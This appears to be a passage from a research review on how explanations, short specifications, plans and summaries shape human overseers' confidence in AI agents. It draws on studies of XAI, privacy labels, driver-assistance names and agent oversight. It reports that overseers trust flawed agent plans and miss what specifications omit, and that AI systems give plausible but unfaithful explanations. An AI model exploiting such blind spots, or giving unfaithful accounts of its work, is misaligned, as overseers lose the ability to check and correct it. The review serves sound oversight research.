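A specification is supposed to tell the overseer about an agent's limits. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) examined whether explanations help people notice a limit that nobody has told them about. They used AI systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason for each answer. For half of the items, the system received the picture in grey while participants saw it in colour. They kept only items that the system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in grey, so they could attribute the error to the missing colour.

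The explanations did not reveal the fault. When asked what season a picture showed, one system answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry, although it had received no colour information. Such systems can often guess a likely colour from the question or the rest of the scene.

Eighty people saw answers with explanations and another eighty saw the answers alone. On the grey items, people who saw explanations rated every ability higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of this may have been reasonable, since an explanation that correctly mentions a metal cylinder is evidence that the system can recognise shapes and materials. But ratings of the ability to recognise colours rose as well, from averages of 1.7 to 1.8 across the systems without explanations to averages of 1.9 to 2.4 with them. Both groups could see that the answers were wrong, and both suspected colour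 slightly more than the other abilities. The ratings stayed low, so the explanations improved a bad impression a little but did not make a broken system look sound. Participants also judged a mixture of systems, with some items in colour and some in grey, so they had little chance to work out the limits of any one system.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger effect (XAI stands for explainable AI). The 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. The others could also explore explanations of it, either on a dashboard or by chatting with an assistant. Two versions of the assistant followed a script, and a third used the language model GPT-4 to answer questions in free text.

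He and colleagues looked at cases where a participant was right at first and the model was wrong. People without explanations kept their correct answer 57% of the time. The figure was 29% with the dashboard, 23% with the basic scripted assistant and 11% with the GPT-4 assistant. Only the GPT-4 assistant was significantly worse than the dashboard. Participants spent about an hour on the study with the GPT-4 assistant and 22 minutes without explanations, so haste is unlikely to explain the GPT-4 group's lower figure.

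The explanations helped in the opposite cases, where the participant had been wrong and the model right. People switched to the right answer 35% of the time without explanations and 48% to 60% of the time with them, although only the basic scripted assistant was significantly better than no explanation. Explanations made people follow the model more often but didn't help them tell when to follow it. The gains roughly offset the losses, and final accuracy stayed between 62% and 67% in all groups.

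He and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth causes this. They didn't measure the illusion, and their results fit it only in part. People with the dashboard or a scripted assistant rated the system as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. But the GPT-4 group, which over-relied on the model more than any other group, did not rate it significantly higher than the group without explanations. The GPT-4 group was also the worst of those with explanations at identifying the features that mattered most to the model. Perhaps a fluent assistant persuades people without making them feel that they understand.

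### When explanations help or lower trust

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which felt and tested understanding rose together. The 213 participants adjusted the settings of a simulated machine to produce a soft-boiled egg, starting from settings that an AI system recommended. They cooked three eggs with the recommendation alone, then three with an added explanation that identified which settings to leave alone and gave a range for the others. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. Average agreement with "I was able to understand how the egg cooking machine works" rose from 3.1 to 3.7 out of 5, and trust rose slightly. Because the explanations always came second, some of the improvement may be due to practice. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat every gain in confidence as an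 illusion. A two-sentence version of the explanation worked about as well as a chart or a list of rules.

In other studies, poor explanations made people trust the system less. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an image classifier, and those who saw explanations that made little sense to a human underestimated its accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

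Papenmeier and colleagues asked people to label tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with the help of a classifier. They used three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. As an explanation, some people saw the four words that had most influenced the classifier highlighted, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlighting. The analysis covered 286 people. Explanations did not raise reported trust in any of the classifiers. For the most accurate one, trust averaged 3.0 out of 5 without highlighting and 2.7 with either kind. People also felt they understood that classifier slightly less when words were highlighted.

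Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often people replaced a correct label with the classifier's wrong one. For the most accurate classifier, this happened in 6% of the possible cases without highlighting, 17% with random words highlighted and 36% with the words that had mattered to the classifier. So people reported less trust in this classifier when it came with faithful explanations, yet they adopted its wrong labels six times as often as without highlighting. These percentages rest on few cases, however. The classifier made about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, and each group had about 32 people, so the difference between 6% and 36% is roughly that between two people and eleven. For the classifier that was right 76% of the time, highlighting made almost no difference to this measure. Papenmeier and colleagues say the measure needs further validation.

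*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the subject of agents. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Programmers write out the goals, conditions and preferences of such agents, so that software can derive an explanation from them. A full explanation lists everything that led to an action, while a contrastive one lists only what made the agent do this instead of some alternative. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to fetch coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six items, including that Ann is not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The explanation of why it took its own card and not a colleague's has two items, that it has a card and that it prefers using its own.

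Winikoff gave people one kind of explanation or none for the actions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. Median trust in the two systems was 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5 with full explanations, 3.3 to 3.5 with none, and 3.5 to 3.7 with contrastive ones. For both systems, trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Winikoff writes in the paper's discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but that difference was not statistically significant. In two of the six scenarios, however, people with full explanations were significantly less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing.

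### Length, task or measure

Winikoff's contrastive explanations differ from the full ones in content as well as length, since they answer a narrower question. The results therefore don't establish that shorter texts produce more trust, a finding that would support the worry about short specifications. Participants also didn't always prefer the shorter text. They preferred the full explanation in two of the scenarios and the contrastive one in two others. Winikoff treats both the robot and the drone as trustworthy. If so, trusting them more was no mistake, and nobody had to predict what either would do next. In the loan study by He and colleagues, the people who got the most elaborate explanations relied on the model too much. None of these experiments varied length while holding everything else constant, so they give no good reason to think that a longer specification would correct false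 confidence.

The task seems to explain more of the disagreement. Most people can judge for themselves whether a tweet is offensive or what an image shows, and many have opinions about Eurovision songs. In these tasks, a silly explanation can reveal that something is wrong with the system, and people can fall back on their own judgement. Few people know the best age to claim a pension, and in that task an empty message satisfied participants as much as a useful one. The picture study doesn't fit this pattern perfectly, because explanations improved participants' ratings a little even though they could see for themselves that the answers were wrong. The pattern was also noticed after the fact, across studies that differ in many other ways.

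An overseer who reads a specification before the agent has acted is probably more like the people choosing a pension age. An accounts manager, for example, knows what should happen to an invoice but has no behaviour yet to compare with the text. However, the manager has more at stake than a crowd worker, and in the experiment by Langer and colleagues, people attended to the content of a reason when compliance had greater consequences.

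The studies also disagree partly because they measured different things. Satisfaction, trust, felt understanding, reliance and accurate prediction can change independently, as they did in the tweet experiment. A finding that explanations lower trust therefore doesn't show that they reduce false confidence.

### From one decision to a description in advance

Nearly all these explanations concern single decisions. The reader sees the input, such as a loan application or a picture, and the system's output, and the explanation connects the two. A specification is written before any decision and has to cover all of them. An agent's plan for one task falls somewhere in between. The experiments support a fairly firm conclusion that people often can't tell from an explanation whether to accept a single decision, and that their sense of having understood is a poor guide. It is less certain how this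 applies to specifications.

Chromik and colleagues' prediction questions come closest to an overseer's position, because participants had to apply what they had read to new cases. The model had only seven inputs, and participants had seen at least 16 worked examples and could try out more. A new overseer has three lines of text about an agent that may take dozens of steps. On that experiment's rating scale, knowing what a system has access to and what it produces is rated 1, and many short specifications offer little more. Overseers might therefore predict worse than the participants did. But they might also be more modest about their understanding, because the table of contributions looked like an account of the model's inner workings, and a few lines about invoices and thresholds may not.

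Some research does deal with descriptions that people receive in advance. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, told people how accurate a model had been on test data and then let them see how it performed. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected people's trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change with what they observed. However, an accuracy figure is much easier to check against experience than a line like "never changes supplier bank details", because an overseer may work with an agent for a year before a case comes up that tests it.

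Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *AI enhances our performance*, told people that an AI system would help them with a task when no such system existed. Participants expected to do well with it even when the researchers described it negatively. Like the crowd workers' ratings before any explanation, this suggests that people start with a good deal of confidence. A fair experiment on specifications would have to measure overseers' confidence before they read anything, because otherwise researchers would attribute existing optimism to the text.

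## Comprehension tests and surveys: what readers think a document covers

Readers can allow for the gaps in a text only if they notice them. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested how well people notice such gaps. They showed 200 British crowd workers explanations of a model that uses seven measurements, such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, all accurate. A chart ranked the seven measurements by their overall importance to the model. A map showed how one patient's result would change if two of the measurements changed. A one-sentence counterfactual gave the smallest change that would reverse a patient's result. The fourth explanation was the model itself, shown as a decision tree or an equation.

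For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of the statements. One counterfactual explanation was that a patient would have had a low-risk result with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. Participants had to judge whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven measurements for this patient. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the explanation gave no information about the other five.

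| Explanation | Right about what it conveyed | Right about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual sentence | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates based on the paper's regression coefficients. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time, so on three of the four explanations participants apparently did worse than chance at recognising a gap.

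For statements that the explanations settled, average confidence was 72 and average accuracy was 64%. For the other statements, average confidence was 67 and average accuracy was roughly 28%. If the ratings are treated as percentages, false confidence was about 8 points for the first group and about 39 points for the second. The 39-point figure depends on the estimates in the table. Even without those estimates, participants can't have been right about more than 47% of the second group, because they chose "cannot infer" fewer than 1.9 times in eight answers. False confidence for that group was therefore at least 20 points.

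People who missed a gap were also more confident than people who recognised it. This difference was significant for the chart and for the model itself, but not for the map or the counterfactual.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that people over-read the explanations they find easiest to understand the most. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The map and the chart were the easiest to understand and had the lowest scores for gaps, but neither score differed significantly from that of the model itself, which was the hardest to understand. Only the counterfactual scored significantly better than the other three. It was also a single sentence, and participants complained more about its lack of detail than about any other explanation's. Brevity may therefore do less harm when a text looks incomplete. A three-line specification with the headings "Purpose", "Scope" and "Limits"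 probably looks more complete than the single-sentence counterfactual about glucose.

The questionnaire may explain part of the error. People who are asked whether a statement is true tend to assume there is an answer. On the estimates above, participants chose "cannot infer" for about 28% of the statements that had no answer and about 19% of those that had one, so they may have been generally reluctant to use that option. An overseer could be similarly reluctant to say "the specification doesn't cover that" when a colleague asks whether the agent will pay a particular invoice, because it can sound like admitting they haven't read the specification.

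Xuan and colleagues measured one kind of mistake, in which readers assume that a text is complete. Research on privacy notices and driver-assistance systems has found three others: readers misunderstand terms, assume that someone has verified the text, and mistake a disclosure for a promise.

### Assuming that the text is complete

An overseer who has read only the specification "reads supplier invoices and schedules payments" may confidently predict that the agent will compare each invoice with the delivery note. The text gives no basis for that prediction or its opposite.

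People can make this mistake even when they have good reason to be suspicious. In Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure game, one player saw a secret number and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. That player earned more if the other player guessed a high number, while the guesser earned more for accuracy. Silence should therefore have suggested a low number, but guesses after silence were too high on average. The guessers at least knew that a number was being withheld, whereas an overseer often doesn't know what a specification omits. But the silent player always had something to reveal, while a vendor may not, so we can't infer from the game how large the effect would be for specifications.

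An experiment on cars comes closer to testing specifications. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes how Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people a description of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. One group's description was accurate, another's omitted potential problems, and the third's added problems that didn't exist. After reading, the groups had very different ideas of what the system could do. They then made three trips in a driving simulator over six weeks, and their beliefs became more accurate. Trust grew in the groups given the accurate and overly negative descriptions, but it fell in the group whose description omitted problems, and that group ended with the least trust.

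This result suggests that omissions mislead people at first and that experience can correct the misunderstanding. But experience can also make people forget warnings. In a later study by Beggiato and colleagues, which Singer and Jenness also describe, 15 drivers learned about a similar system and then drove with it ten times over two months. They tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never encountered. An overseer of the invoice agent might likewise remember the 5,000-euro threshold, because it comes up every week, and forget a warning about invoices in foreign currencies. Warnings about the rarest cases are the easiest to forget, and they may be the ones the overseer needs most.

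People also use experience to form expectations about cases they haven't seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, business, arithmetic and puzzles.

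For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's minds about whether it would get the other right, which is sensible when the questions have nothing in common. When people did change their minds, they could be badly wrong. One model correctly worked out which position a football player ended up in after several swaps. This made people more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem about another player, but it got that one wrong.

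Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the real performance of eight models. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b_i$ be the probability that people give to a correct answer after seeing the model answer something else. (A small language model trained on the survey estimated these beliefs.) The score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \left[\, y_i b_i + \alpha (1-y_i)(1-b_i)\,\right]}{\sum_i \left[\, y_i + \alpha (1-y_i)\,\right]} .$$

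The weight $\alpha$ is how much worse it is to rely on a wrong answer than to miss out on a right one. A person should use the model only when $b_i$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% for $\alpha = 1$ and 99% for $\alpha = 99$. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

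But the differences at the 99% threshold are tiny, and the scores come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The best score was 0.392, for a much smaller model called Alpaca. Almost all the weight at that threshold falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the scores mean that, for all eight models, people put the chance of a correct answer at slightly over 60% on questions the model failed. This overconfidence is a firmer finding than any ranking of the models.

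An overseer who sees the invoice agent read a crumpled Portuguese receipt may similarly conclude that it can add up the lines on a clean English one. How often such a conclusion is wrong today is an open question. The eight models are very old, current ones make far fewer mistakes on exam questions like these, and people's expectations have probably changed. The participants also judged single answers, whereas an agent has to get a series of steps right. Researchers would need to repeat the study with current agents before applying its numbers to them.

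### Misreading terms

Sometimes the text does cover the case, but the developer who wrote it and the reader understand a word differently. The developer has decided what the word covers, and the reader doesn't know about that decision. This differs from Hart's open texture, where nobody has made that decision.

App stores provide a good test of this, because Apple and Google require apps to carry privacy labels, which are short standard summaries of the data an app collects and what it uses them for. Keswani, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *User Understandings of Technical Terms in App Privacy Labels*, first asked 46 phone users about the terms on these labels, mostly by having them define the terms in their own words. At least two thirds of the participants gave a correct or partly correct definition for 40 of the 47 Android terms and 21 of the 41 iPhone terms they had to define. Keswani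 and colleagues then gave 383 other people multiple-choice questions on 27 terms that had caused trouble. Four of these were:

| Term | Official meaning | Common misreading | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Info | Ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, biometric data and the like | Includes phone numbers, names and addresses (75%) | 5% |
| Device ID | A code that identifies one particular device | Includes information that doesn't identify the device (76%) | 10% |
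| App Interactions | How a person uses the app | How apps interact with each other (41%) | 19% |
| Developer Communications | Using data to send people news about the app or its developer | Using data to improve the app (30%) | 30% |

These figures exaggerate how badly people understand the labels as a whole, because Keswani and colleagues picked the 27 terms for being difficult. The scoring was also strict for some terms. Three quarters of participants knew that "Diagnostics" covers loading time and battery life, but only 9% chose that answer without adding wrong ones. Most of the others had the right general idea but thought the term covered more than it does.

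Reading a term broadly can make an app look worse or better, depending on whether the app's label lists that term. If the label lists "Sensitive Info" among the data the app collects, someone who thinks this includes phone numbers will suspect the app of collecting more than it does. If the label doesn't list it, the same person may conclude that the app doesn't collect phone numbers. A list of limits on an agent works like the second case, because the more a reader thinks a limit covers, the safer the agent looks. Suppose a limit says the agent "never changes supplier bank details". The developer means the record stored in the accounts system, but the overseer thinks it covers any account number the agent uses. The agent could then leave the record alone and send one payment to the account number printed on the invoice. The overseer would think this broke the limit, but the developer wouldn't.

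Everyday words reduce this problem but don't remove it. Android's labels divide data into "collected" and "shared", and most participants could define both words. Apple's equivalents, such as "Data Used to Track You", were harder to understand. Yet 10 of the 22 Android users wrongly thought an app must report data it processes only on the phone. "Schedules payments" is also made of everyday words, but an overseer may take it to mean the agent proposes a date for someone to confirm, when the agent actually instructs the bank.

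People don't always know that they have misunderstood. Keswani and colleagues cite a study by Balash and colleagues in which people felt confident that they understood "Data Used to Track You". In the multiple-choice test, only 41% picked the correct definition. Different people took part in the two studies, so the comparison is rough.

People can also misunderstand what a limit prevents even when software enforces it perfectly. Android's permissions, for example, control what an app can access on the phone. When Felt and colleagues tested people's understanding of these permissions in 2012, participants answered 21% of the questions correctly, according to Keswani and colleagues. Many couldn't connect a permission's name to the risks of granting it.

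### What people infer from a name

A system's name is its shortest description. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, studied the names of five driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed but require the driver to stay attentive. Teoh (2020), *What's in a name?*, reports a telephone survey in which 2,005 drivers each answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random, and were told nothing else about the systems. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For the other names, including "Super Cruise" and "Traffic Jam Assist", the figure was 33% or less. Six per cent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. A separate survey, AAA's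 *What's In A Name?* (2018), found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves.

Because Teoh assigned the names at random, the name must have caused the difference in answers. But people who know only a name have to guess, and drivers normally learn more before they set off. Singer and Jenness tested what happens when they do by training 90 drivers to use the same Cadillac system under one of two invented names. The material for "DriveAssist" emphasised the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility, while the material for "AutonoDrive" emphasised what the system could do and how much work it saved. Both versions were accurate and included all important safety information.

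After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers knew they had to watch the road the whole time, but they disagreed about what the car could do. Singer and Jenness described eight possible collisions, such as a deer walking towards the lane, and asked whether the car would avoid them without help. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in all eight cases that it would. More of that group also wrongly believed that the system responded to vehicles behind and beside the car, although there was no such claim in the training material. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using the system.

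The drivers then used the system for about 31 miles of motorway. They became more confident on several questions, including about things the car couldn't do. In the DriveAssist group, the share who thought the car would slow down for a tight bend when the set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%. The uneventful drive apparently reassured them about situations they hadn't encountered. Experience doesn't always have this effect, since it brought people closer to the truth in the simulator study by Beggiato and Krems.

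The two versions differed in tone, photographs and emphasis as well as name, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name. Owners' attitudes also depend on more than names. In an IIHS survey of 600 owners, reported by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, 53% of those with Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. Yet in Teoh's survey, "Super Cruise" had sounded less capable than "Autopilot". IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* points to the systems' design, advertisements in which Super Cruise drivers clap along to a song, and differences between the owners.

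People can understand their own role and still misjudge the machine, and this is the finding that transfers best to agents. The overseer of an agent called "Autonomous Payables" could correctly answer that they are responsible for every payment and still expect the agent to catch a duplicate. A line such as "you remain responsible for all payments" would be true, and the overseer would believe it, but it wouldn't help them predict what the agent will do.

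### Assuming that somebody has checked

Readers also form beliefs about how a text was produced. Keswani and colleagues cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues with 24 iPhone users, who assumed that Apple had produced or validated the privacy labels in its store. App developers actually supply the information. The assumption is understandable, because the labels appear on Apple's pages in Apple's design and Apple requires them, but the requirement doesn't mean that Apple has checked them.

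People also overestimate what the rules require. Of the 22 Android users whom Keswani and colleagues questioned, 21 wrongly thought that an app's label must report data shared with governments in response to legal requests. Someone who believes this will take a label that doesn't mention governments as evidence that the app has never given them any data, even though the label would look the same if it had.

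Both samples are too small to show how common these beliefs are, but short specifications appear in settings that can lead readers to make the same assumption. An overseer may first see the invoice agent in a software marketplace, or in a company catalogue beside tools that the IT department has approved. The page has the marketplace's logo and the same headings as every other entry, so the overseer could reasonably suppose that somebody tested the claim "never changes supplier bank details" before publishing it. But the vendor may just have typed the claim into a form, and the IT department may have checked how people log in to the agent and left its behaviour to the accounts department.

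This mistake can make the others worse. A reader who believes that an independent body has checked a text has more reason to think it complete, since a checker would presumably have asked about missing limits. In terms of the four-step argument from Grice, the reader has less reason to suspect that the author is uncooperative or ignorant.

### Taking a disclosure for a promise

A privacy policy states what a company does with people's data, which may include selling them. Many people think that having such a policy means the company keeps the data to itself. Turow, Hennessy and Draper, in *Persistent Misperceptions*, compare six surveys of American internet users between 2003 and 2015. The wording varied, but in 2015 the statement was that a website with a privacy policy will not share the user's information with other websites or companies without permission. This is false, and the share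 of people who accepted it or a similar statement was:

| Year | 2003 | 2005 | 2009 | 2012 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 59% | 71% | 73% | 65% | 54% | 63% |

These percentages leave out people who said they didn't know. Pew Research Center's *Half of online Americans don’t know what a privacy policy is* reports that 52% of all participants in 2014 answered incorrectly, 44% answered correctly and 3% gave no answer. Its statement, that the policy "ensures" that the company keeps all the information confidential, was also more extreme.

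Turow and colleagues used nearly the same wording in 2009, 2012 and 2015, and they report a significant fall in wrong answers. The fall is less clear as a share of everyone interviewed, because more people were unsure in 2012 than in 2015. On that basis, about 62%, 53% and 58% held the wrong belief. People also tend to agree with survey statements, and agreeing was the wrong answer every time, which may have raised all the figures. This tendency is unlikely to account for a majority in six surveys, but none of them included a true statement for comparison to rule it out.

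Turow told Pew that many people look only at the label and never read the policy, and that the words "privacy policy" suggest protection. These people assume their privacy is protected because a document about privacy exists, not because they misread anything in it.

People who misunderstood privacy policies were more likely to agree that existing laws and practices protect consumers reasonably well. In 2009, 62% of them agreed, compared with 44% of those who understood the policies. In 2012 the figures were 62% and 40%. Turow and colleagues suggest that people who feel protected may take more risks with their data. The surveys can't show which belief came first, since someone who already trusts the law may assume that it forbids sharing data.

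If the invoice agent's specification had a fourth line, "Fraud: see our fraud policy," an overseer could easily assume that the agent looks for fraud. Under that policy, the agent might do no fraud checks and the customer might bear any loss. The heading "Limits" could similarly reassure an overseer that the developer has thought about limits, but a list of instructed limits only discloses what the developer told the agent to do. An overseer who reads it as a guarantee has made the same mistake as the people who thought a privacy policy would keep their data private.

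However, the surveys were about documents that people hadn't opened, and most people have little reason to open a privacy policy. An overseer who reads a three-line specification has at least seen the whole text. The figures are therefore more relevant to the long documents a specification links to than to the specification itself.

### Would professionals read more carefully?

Nearly all these participants were members of the public, and many were paid a few pounds or dollars for 15 minutes of their time. An accounts manager responsible for an agent has more reason to read carefully, knows the subject, and can ask the vendor questions, so professional overseers might make far fewer of these mistakes.

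In the study by Xuan and colleagues, more educated participants did better on statements about what the explanations conveyed and on statements about what they left out. But moving from the lowest of five levels of education to the highest raised the predicted score on what was left out by only about 0.7 out of 4. A background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics improved scores on what the explanations conveyed but didn't significantly improve scores on what they left out. That second estimate was still positive, and only 61 participants had such a background, so a moderate benefit remains possible. In the privacy surveys too, graduates and people with high incomes gave fewer wrong answers, yet Turow and colleagues' model predicted that most people in every group they examined would be wrong.

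Knowing about AI doesn't fully protect readers either. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using tools that explain machine learning models. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. The study didn't compare them with other people, so they may still have done better than crowd workers would have.

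People who explain a product to others can also misunderstand it. Singer and Jenness cite research in which interviewers posed as customers and asked car salespeople from six brands about driver-assistance technology. Many gave inadequate or wrong information about systems that affect safety. Keswani and colleagues mention interviews suggesting that some privacy labels contain errors because the developers filling them in misunderstand them. An overseer who asks the vendor's representative what "schedules payments" means may therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

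None of this research tested the effect of knowing the work, which is probably an overseer's greatest advantage. An accounts manager who has dealt with credit notes, duplicates and suppliers who change banks may notice at once that a specification doesn't mention them. The drivers in Singer and Jenness's experiment offer a partial comparison. They had held a licence for at least three years and drove at least three days a week, but had never used a system of this kind. Their experience didn't stop the AutonoDrive group from crediting the car with abilities it lacked. It may even have made this mistake more likely, since good drivers watch the cars behind and beside them and might assume that anything able to drive would do so too.

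## Studies of people who oversee agents through plans and summaries

Overseers usually see more than an agent's specification. Many agents propose a plan before they start a task and write a summary when they finish. Because plans and summaries describe a particular task, they should be easier to check than a short, general specification.

### Trust in sound and flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 crowd workers gave an agent six simulated everyday jobs: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, changing an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. For each job, the agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a request to a booking service.

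Four groups of about 60 people took part. One group only watched the agent plan and act. A second could edit the plan, a third could correct or replace each action, and a fourth could do both. This design lets researchers estimate the effect of each kind of involvement separately.

Three of the six plans were flawed. The plan for the currency job, for example, put two required transactions into one main step. The agent performs only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained to participants, so it would leave one transaction out.

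Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5 and scored the answers like this:

$$\text{calibrated trust} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the person trusted a plan rated 5} \\ 1 & \text{if the person distrusted a plan rated below 5} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score averaged between 0.75 and 0.97 on the sound plans, depending on the task and the group, and between 0.03 and 0.27 on the flawed ones. Every group averaged 0.50 or 0.51 overall. A person who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 0.50, because three plans were sound and three were flawed.

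For the 63 people who only watched, the scores translate into these shares:

| Job | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | sound | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of them trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one. In the other group that couldn't edit plans, the figures were 89% and 87%. The quality of a plan therefore made almost no difference to whether people trusted it. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them seem plausible. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

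The calibrated trust score can be harsh because it judges trust by the quality of the plan, even when the outcome doesn't match. The credit card plan had a flaw but led to a correct result 78% of the time, so most people who trusted it were right about the outcome and still scored 0. People who trusted the plan for the trip to Japan scored 1 because the plan was fine, although the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

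Comparing trust with results avoids this problem. Across the six jobs, the people who only watched trusted 87% of the plans, but 54% of the results were correct. The 33-point gap is only a rough measure of false confidence, because a "yes" isn't a probability and because the question was whether the plan "can" provide a correct outcome, which is weaker than saying it will.

Participants who could edit the plans were no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones than participants who couldn't. They were less confident in the plans, which might count as a small reduction in false confidence. Of the 121 who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. On average, their changes slightly improved the currency plan and made all three sound plans worse. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions a similar result from a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate computers,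 where the strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

Watching the agent act was more informative than reading its plan. Among the people who only watched, 11% distrusted the currency plan beforehand, and 48% distrusted the execution afterwards. About half still accepted a result that was wrong every time.

Every participant saw a plan, so the experiment can't show how much they would have trusted the agent without one. All the flawed plans were for the jobs that people in a small pilot had rated as riskier, which should have made participants more careful, if anything.

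### Good plans that ended badly

A correct plan didn't guarantee a correct result either. Across all four groups, the final plan had the top rating in 717 cases, and the agent still got the wrong result in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but filled in a wrong detail. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce a usable action at some step.

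The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very weak by 2026 standards, so this failure rate is badly out of date. The finding about people is separate, because they judged the plans before the agent carried them out. But a better agent could make their trust less harmful. If the agent noticed that one step of the currency plan contained two transactions and performed both, trusting that plan would do no harm.

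A plan is also more specific than a specification. The invoice agent's plan might be to match an invoice to its purchase order, check the amount and schedule the payment. An overseer can compare those steps with the invoice on the screen. With only the specification, the overseer has to work out what the agent will do with this invoice before judging whether that is right. If people overlook flaws in plans, they are likely to overlook them in specifications, which are harder to check. But people may also have less confidence in a general, three-line specification than in a detailed plan, and nobody has compared the two.

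### A summary that helped people find errors

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people decide whether to accept an agent's answer once it has finished a task. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. The agent, part of a system called Magentic-UI, operated a web browser and recorded its steps in text and screenshots.

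In the first study, participants worked with the existing display. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, most commonly because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three of them noticed. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and several had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check.

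The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A short text described the answer and how the agent reached it, with links to evidence. A specification summary listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked off those the agent had met, and listed the assumptions behind the answer, for example that the family wouldn't bring guests to a museum. The specification summary differs from a short agent specification because it covers one finished task, but both are meant to put what matters into a few lines.

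The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Summary | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification summary | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification summary did best on both kinds of answer, and on average participants also liked it best. This is evidence against the idea that condensing an agent's work into a few lines must mislead people. The content of those lines seems to matter. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and they made this mistake most with the flowchart, which emphasised the process. The specification summary drew their attention to the result and to choices they might not have known the agent had made. One participant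 valued it because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other two designs had suggested confidence where there was none.

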